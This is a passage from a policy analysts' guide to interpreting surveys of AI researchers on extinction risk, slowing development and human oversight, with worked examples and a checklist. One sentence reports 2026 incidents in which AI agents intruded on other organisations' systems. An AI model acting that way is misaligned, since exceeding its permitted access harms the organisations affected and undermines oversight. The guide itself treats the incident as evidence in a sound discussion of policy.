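The method works only if the estimates measure the same thing. ESPAI's 38% and the UCL survey's 3.4% come from questions that measured different things, so their average, 21%, is meaningless.

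Averaging surveys gives the full gain in precision only if their errors are unrelated. In that case, the average of three surveys with a spread of 10 points each has a spread of 5.8 points. The spread is 8.2 points if the correlation between any two of the errors is 0.5, and still 10 if all three surveys share the same error. The 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI had the same organisers and nearly the same questions, so an analyst who counts them as two independent findings counts some of the same error twice.

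### Finding where the decision would change

Most decisions that depend on an uncertain number have a break-even point, the value at which the better choice changes. If the whole range of plausible values lies on one side of that point, further argument about the survey won't change the decision.

An invented example shows how this works for risk estimates. A government is considering a safety measure that would run for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and remove one-hundredth of the risk that AI causes human extinction in that time. It values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. If the risk is p, the measure is worth

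p × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion = p × $80 trillion

and the break-even risk is the total cost divided by $80 trillion. The last two columns compare it with the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Cost per year | Break-even risk | If the risk is 0.38% (superforecasters) | If the risk is 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.09% | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| $10 billion | 0.9% | Not worth doing | Worth doing |
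| $100 billion | 9% | Not worth doing | Not worth doing |

The eightfold disagreement between the two groups affects the decision only for the middle row. An official considering the $1 billion measure could use either estimate, but the college graduates' answer of 1 in 15 million would rule out all three measures.

The calculation depends just as much on the assumption that the measure removes one-hundredth of the risk. If the measure removed half as much, every break-even point would double. AI researchers may know more about whether a particular safety test would catch a dangerous model than about the odds of extinction, but surveys seldom ask them about such tests.

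Sometimes respondents fall into two camps, and the middle of the range describes neither. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, respondents split almost evenly over how widely the ability to build frontier AI will spread, and few chose anything between a few actors and dozens. CFR attributes the split to incompatible views of how AI will develop. One group expects models to keep improving with ever larger amounts of computing power and data, which keeps development expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs that make capable models small and cheap. Licensing the few largest data centres would work only if the first group is right. Planners would do better to look for measures that help in both cases than to plan for a moderately concentrated industry that few respondents expect.

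### "Many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible"

Suppose a minister would open an inquiry into catastrophic risk if one researcher in ten saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. For ESPAI's 38% to conceal a true share of 10%, worried researchers would have to have been

(38 / 62) / (10 / 90) = 5.5 times

as likely to answer as the rest. The largest ratio in the benchmark tests was about 2.2. Even with a bias spread of ten points, the range stops at 18%, and changing the wording only raised the share, to as much as 51%.

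The remaining problem is coverage, since ESPAI's list included at most 13% of the names on the UCL team's list. If nobody outside the six venues shared the concern, the share in the wider field could be as low as 5%. That is hard to believe, because between 4% and 12% of the UCL respondents named existential risk, loss of control or a closely related danger as their single greatest worry, and many more must consider such a danger possible without putting it first.

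The minister can therefore treat the claim as settled and open the inquiry. The survey also supports other low-cost first steps, such as paying for research or asking companies what they test for. It doesn't show how much to spend on the danger, because that depends on whether the researchers are right.

### "Most AI researchers want a slowdown"

Most of the field probably did not prefer slower AI progress in October 2023. Only 35% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress, while 39% preferred faster. If half of the field had preferred slower progress, those people must have been only about half as likely to answer the survey as everyone else (35 / 65 = 0.54). Critics of ESPAI usually suspect that they were more likely to answer. If the survey's bias has a standard deviation of ten points, the chance that a majority preferred slower progress is about 7%.

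In the UCL survey of summer 2024, about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). Someone who opposes the fastest possible pace may be content with the current one, so this result doesn't show that respondents want to slow down. In the same survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse.

In the November 2026 survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The summary of Sandle's article presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners, but it doesn't give the survey's name, the number of people invited or the wording of the question. Searches in early December 2026 found no report from the survey's own team, though one may exist. Without it, an analyst can't do most of the checks, but can still ask what might explain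 the rise from 35% to more than 50%.

Wording could account for all of it. The Quinnipiac and CBS polls of the American public, taken a week apart, produced shares that differed by 22 points. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two positions that many people keep separate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If 40% of the researchers wanted to slow down and 12% wanted to stop, it would be true that more than half favour slowing or stopping, but a campaigner who used that figure to support a ban would be misleading people.

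Differences in who responded could account for much of the increase in support. If researchers' opinions had not changed since 2023, but supporters of a slowdown were 1.5 times as likely as others to take part in the new survey, it would have found 45% in favour. For these differences alone to raise support to 50%, the ratio would have to be 1.9, which is within the range found in the vaccination surveys.

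Events such as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 could also have changed people's minds. Hendrix describes several months of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, after which several industry leaders called for a more moderate pace. In late September, leading AI scientists warned that the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). A large change in three years would not be strange either, since the share of ESPAI respondents giving at least a 10% chance of disaster fell by 10 points in the fourteen months after the 2022 round.

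Each explanation is big enough to matter, and the available facts don't show how to divide the change between them. They do allow a rough weight. ESPAI's 35% gets a bias spread of 10 points and another 15 for three years of possible change, which combine to 18. A figure that could be anything from 0% to 100% with equal probability has a standard deviation of 29 points, so 29 is a fair spread for a survey that nobody can check. Taking "more than half" as 52%, the weights are 1/18² = 0.0031 and 1/29² = 0.0012, and the combined estimate is

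(0.0031 × 35 + 0.0012 × 52) / 0.0043 = 40%

with a range from about 10% to 70%. The chance that a majority of researchers now want a slowdown comes out at roughly one in four. That number is soft, because both spreads are guesses, but no reasonable choice of spreads would turn it into a confident yes or no.

If the published methods showed that the new survey had a clear list, a reasonable response rate and a question that separated slowing from stopping, its spread might fall to 10 points. It would then carry about three-quarters of the total weight instead of just over a quarter, and the estimate would rise to 48%. Until the methods are published, a briefing could say that about a third of the authors who answered in 2023 preferred slower progress, and that a press article from November 2026 suggests the share has grown.

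An official should also ask whether majority opinion matters to the decision. A government can develop the means to slow AI down, as the July letter requested, without knowing whether most researchers want them used.

### Whether human oversight works

Many AI rules rely on human oversight, where a person checks a system's output and can overrule it. The people who do the checking can report a lot about whether oversight works, but they are in a poor position to estimate how often it fails.

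Suppose 400 professionals who use AI in hospitals, banks and public offices fill in an online form. Of these, 240 (60%) say that in the past year they saw a colleague approve an AI system's recommendation without checking it. The form had a public link, so its response rate can't be calculated. But even if a quarter of the 240 accounts were careless, exaggerated or invented, 180 first-hand accounts would remain, which is ample reason for a regulator to start inspecting.

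The closest real example comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which surveyed 111 national security practitioners. The organisers wanted to hear from "the people who confront these risks and opportunities firsthand". Firsthand experience is a good reason to believe a respondent quoted in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, who pointed to "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use". An official can confirm such a report by asking the office concerned for its guidelines. Firsthand experience is a much weaker reason to believe the forecast in IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, where respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, because working with today's systems doesn't show anyone what systems will do in 2036.

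The invented 60% also says little about how many professionals skip their checks. A person who works with many colleagues has more chances to see a lapse. If a share s of staff sometimes skip the check, and each respondent can observe m colleagues, then

share who see at least one lapse = 1 − (1 − s)^m

Suppose 60% of respondents report seeing a colleague skip checks. If each respondent has 20 colleagues, that result means 4.5% of staff skip checks. If each has three, it means 26%. Several respondents may also have seen the same colleague skip checks, and anyone who had just seen a lapse had more reason to complete the survey.

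Surveys can also overstate how well oversight works, because a reviewer who trusts the machine too much will miss its mistakes and may honestly report no problem. Professionals can say whether they have the time and authority to overrule a system, but not how many of its errors they missed. An employer can estimate how many they miss by planting known errors among the real cases. If reviewers catch 130 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is about 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

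A regulator with a register of hospitals could estimate how common the problem is by sending inspectors to 60 chosen at random. If 12 had no working check, the estimate would be 20%, give or take 10 points. The volunteers' accounts would still help the inspectors know what to look for.

So the survey should carry heavy weight in a decision to inspect and very little in a decision about how many inspectors to hire.

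### How far to defer to researchers

The best argument for using researchers' forecasts is Katja Grace's point that policy already rests on guesses about the future. An official who dismisses a survey as speculation still has a view of the future, usually an unrecorded one that nobody can examine. Researchers' guesses at least come with a spread, and anyone can compare them with later events. AI researchers have mostly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics and coding, and readers can adjust for that error, which they can't do with an official's unrecorded view.

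That is a strong case for preferring a survey to nothing, but officials usually have other evidence, including predictions from forecasters with good track records and tests of current systems. If they combined these sources, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, ESPAI would be one of several inputs.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating AI researchers as privileged predictors but see another use for their opinions. Karanam, describing the same project, says the value of expert views lay "not in their predictive power" but in showing how the people closest to the technology, and most able to steer it, see its risks. On this view, a survey of AI researchers is like a survey of bankers' confidence, which may predict the economy poorly but would still interest a central bank because bankers' beliefs affect their lending.

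The UCL team concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. One practical advantage is that officials can measure existing harms and correct a policy that fails. Critics quoted by Scientific American add that a preoccupation with distant scenarios takes attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. But the argument about prediction doesn't fully support the team's conclusion. If nobody can forecast an unprecedented disaster, nobody can forecast its absence either, so putting all the money into present harms also relies on a guess about the future. The two sides disagree less about surveys than about whether a government should spend money on a danger it can't measure.

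That question also arises in the wider debate about evidence-based AI policy. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some kinds of risk, and that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They recommend that governments begin with rules that help to identify and study risks.

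Both papers favour policies that generate evidence, and a weak survey is most useful for supporting such policies. A duty to report serious AI incidents costs little, can be repealed by a legislature, and would replace some guesses with data. A survey only as informative as 23 randomly sampled answers is enough to justify it. Shutting down a line of research for ten years is expensive and hard to undo, so that decision should rest on much more than a survey.

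### Whose preferences should count

Surveys often combine a question of fact with a question of values. In the IST survey, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each answer combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much is acceptable. National security experience may improve the estimate, but it doesn't give respondents a better claim than a nurse or a farmer to set the threshold, since all of them would suffer the catastrophe.

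Researchers' expertise therefore supports their views on some parts of a policy more than on others. Choosing a test that would reveal whether a model can help to design a weapon is a technical matter, while deciding which institutions should oversee AI is partly a political one. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey that asked 524 authors from two leading machine learning conferences about governance, including direct questions about trust. Their answers are useful because rules that researchers distrust may be hard to enforce. However, a political scientist or an experienced regulator may know more about whether an institution deserves trust.

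Financial interest is harder to allow for because it can bias results in either direction. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that 97.6% of 250 respondents expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* points out, respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the figure measures expectations, not observed acceleration. OpenAI also sells the product. An analyst should widen the bias spread for a result that favours the organisation that paid for it, and look for results from someone else who asked the same question.

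Calls for restraint from people inside the industry may serve their own interests, even when they appear to go against them. *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, a Weizenbaum-Institut interview with the market researcher Sebastian Koth, discusses why companies would ask for rules that could restrict them. A large company might do so because it can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business, and a company that is ahead might want a pause for everyone because it would protect its lead. Neither reason shows that the people calling for restraint are insincere. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also warns that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

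Comparing groups with different interests can help show whether those interests shape the answers. In ESPAI, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% among respondents in both industry and academia, which suggests that employers did not determine the answers. Written statements can also help. Science Media Center Germany's *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (2026) includes nine researchers' views on a slowdown and a section on conflicts of interest. The researchers supported regulation and evaluation and described the risks as real but hard to measure. Nine people can't show what the field thinks, but readers can weigh each argument and see who might profit from it.

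The public should have a say in AI policy regardless of expertise, because it will live with the results and bear the consequences of many of the mistakes. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half consider promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer say the same about competing with China. Because these answers concern goals, an elected government has good reason to follow them even where researchers rank the goals differently.

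Public polls are less useful for choosing policy measures, because the results depend heavily on wording and few respondents are likely to have had a specific law in mind. Policymakers could sensibly take the goals and the acceptable level of risk from the public and its representatives, and ask practitioners what each measure would achieve and what they have seen go wrong. Practitioners still have their vote and, like any other workers, a claim to be heard on rules that affect their jobs.

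### A checklist for policy analysts

| Check | What to do |
|---|---|
| 1. The claim | Write it in one sentence. If it says only that some practitioners hold a view or have seen a problem, confirm a few answers and skip to check 10. |
| 2. The source | Find the survey's own report and questionnaire. If you can't, give the figure almost no weight. |
| 3. Sponsor and dates | Note who paid and when people answered. Widen the range if the result suits the sponsor or major events have happened since. |
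| 4. The list | Ask who had no chance of an invitation, and narrow the claim to the people who did. |
| 5. The replies | Divide those who answered by those invited. Then divide any majority by the remainder. Below 1.5 (a majority under 60%), don't write "most". |
| 6. The question | Read the exact words, including conditions and merged options. If versions gave different results, quote them all. |
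| 7. Real respondents | Ask how the organisers kept out impostors and automated answers. |
| 8. The weighting | Ask which characteristics the team used and where the population totals came from. Don't assume that weighting fixed a difference in opinion. |
| 9. The record | For a forecast, look up how the same people, or people like them, did on earlier questions, and in which direction they missed. |
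| 10. The range | For a percentage, choose a bias spread, write down the reason and calculate the range. For an existence claim, state the minimum number of people. |
| 11. Other evidence | Combine only estimates of the same thing, and count surveys that share a method as less than separate findings. |
| 12. The decision | Find the point at which you would choose differently. If it lies outside the range, decide. If it lies inside, get better evidence or choose a step you can reverse. |
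| 13. Whose view | For a preference, say why this group's wishes should count, what it stands to gain and what the public wants. |
| 14. The sentence | Name the group, the date and the response rate, and keep the question's own words. |
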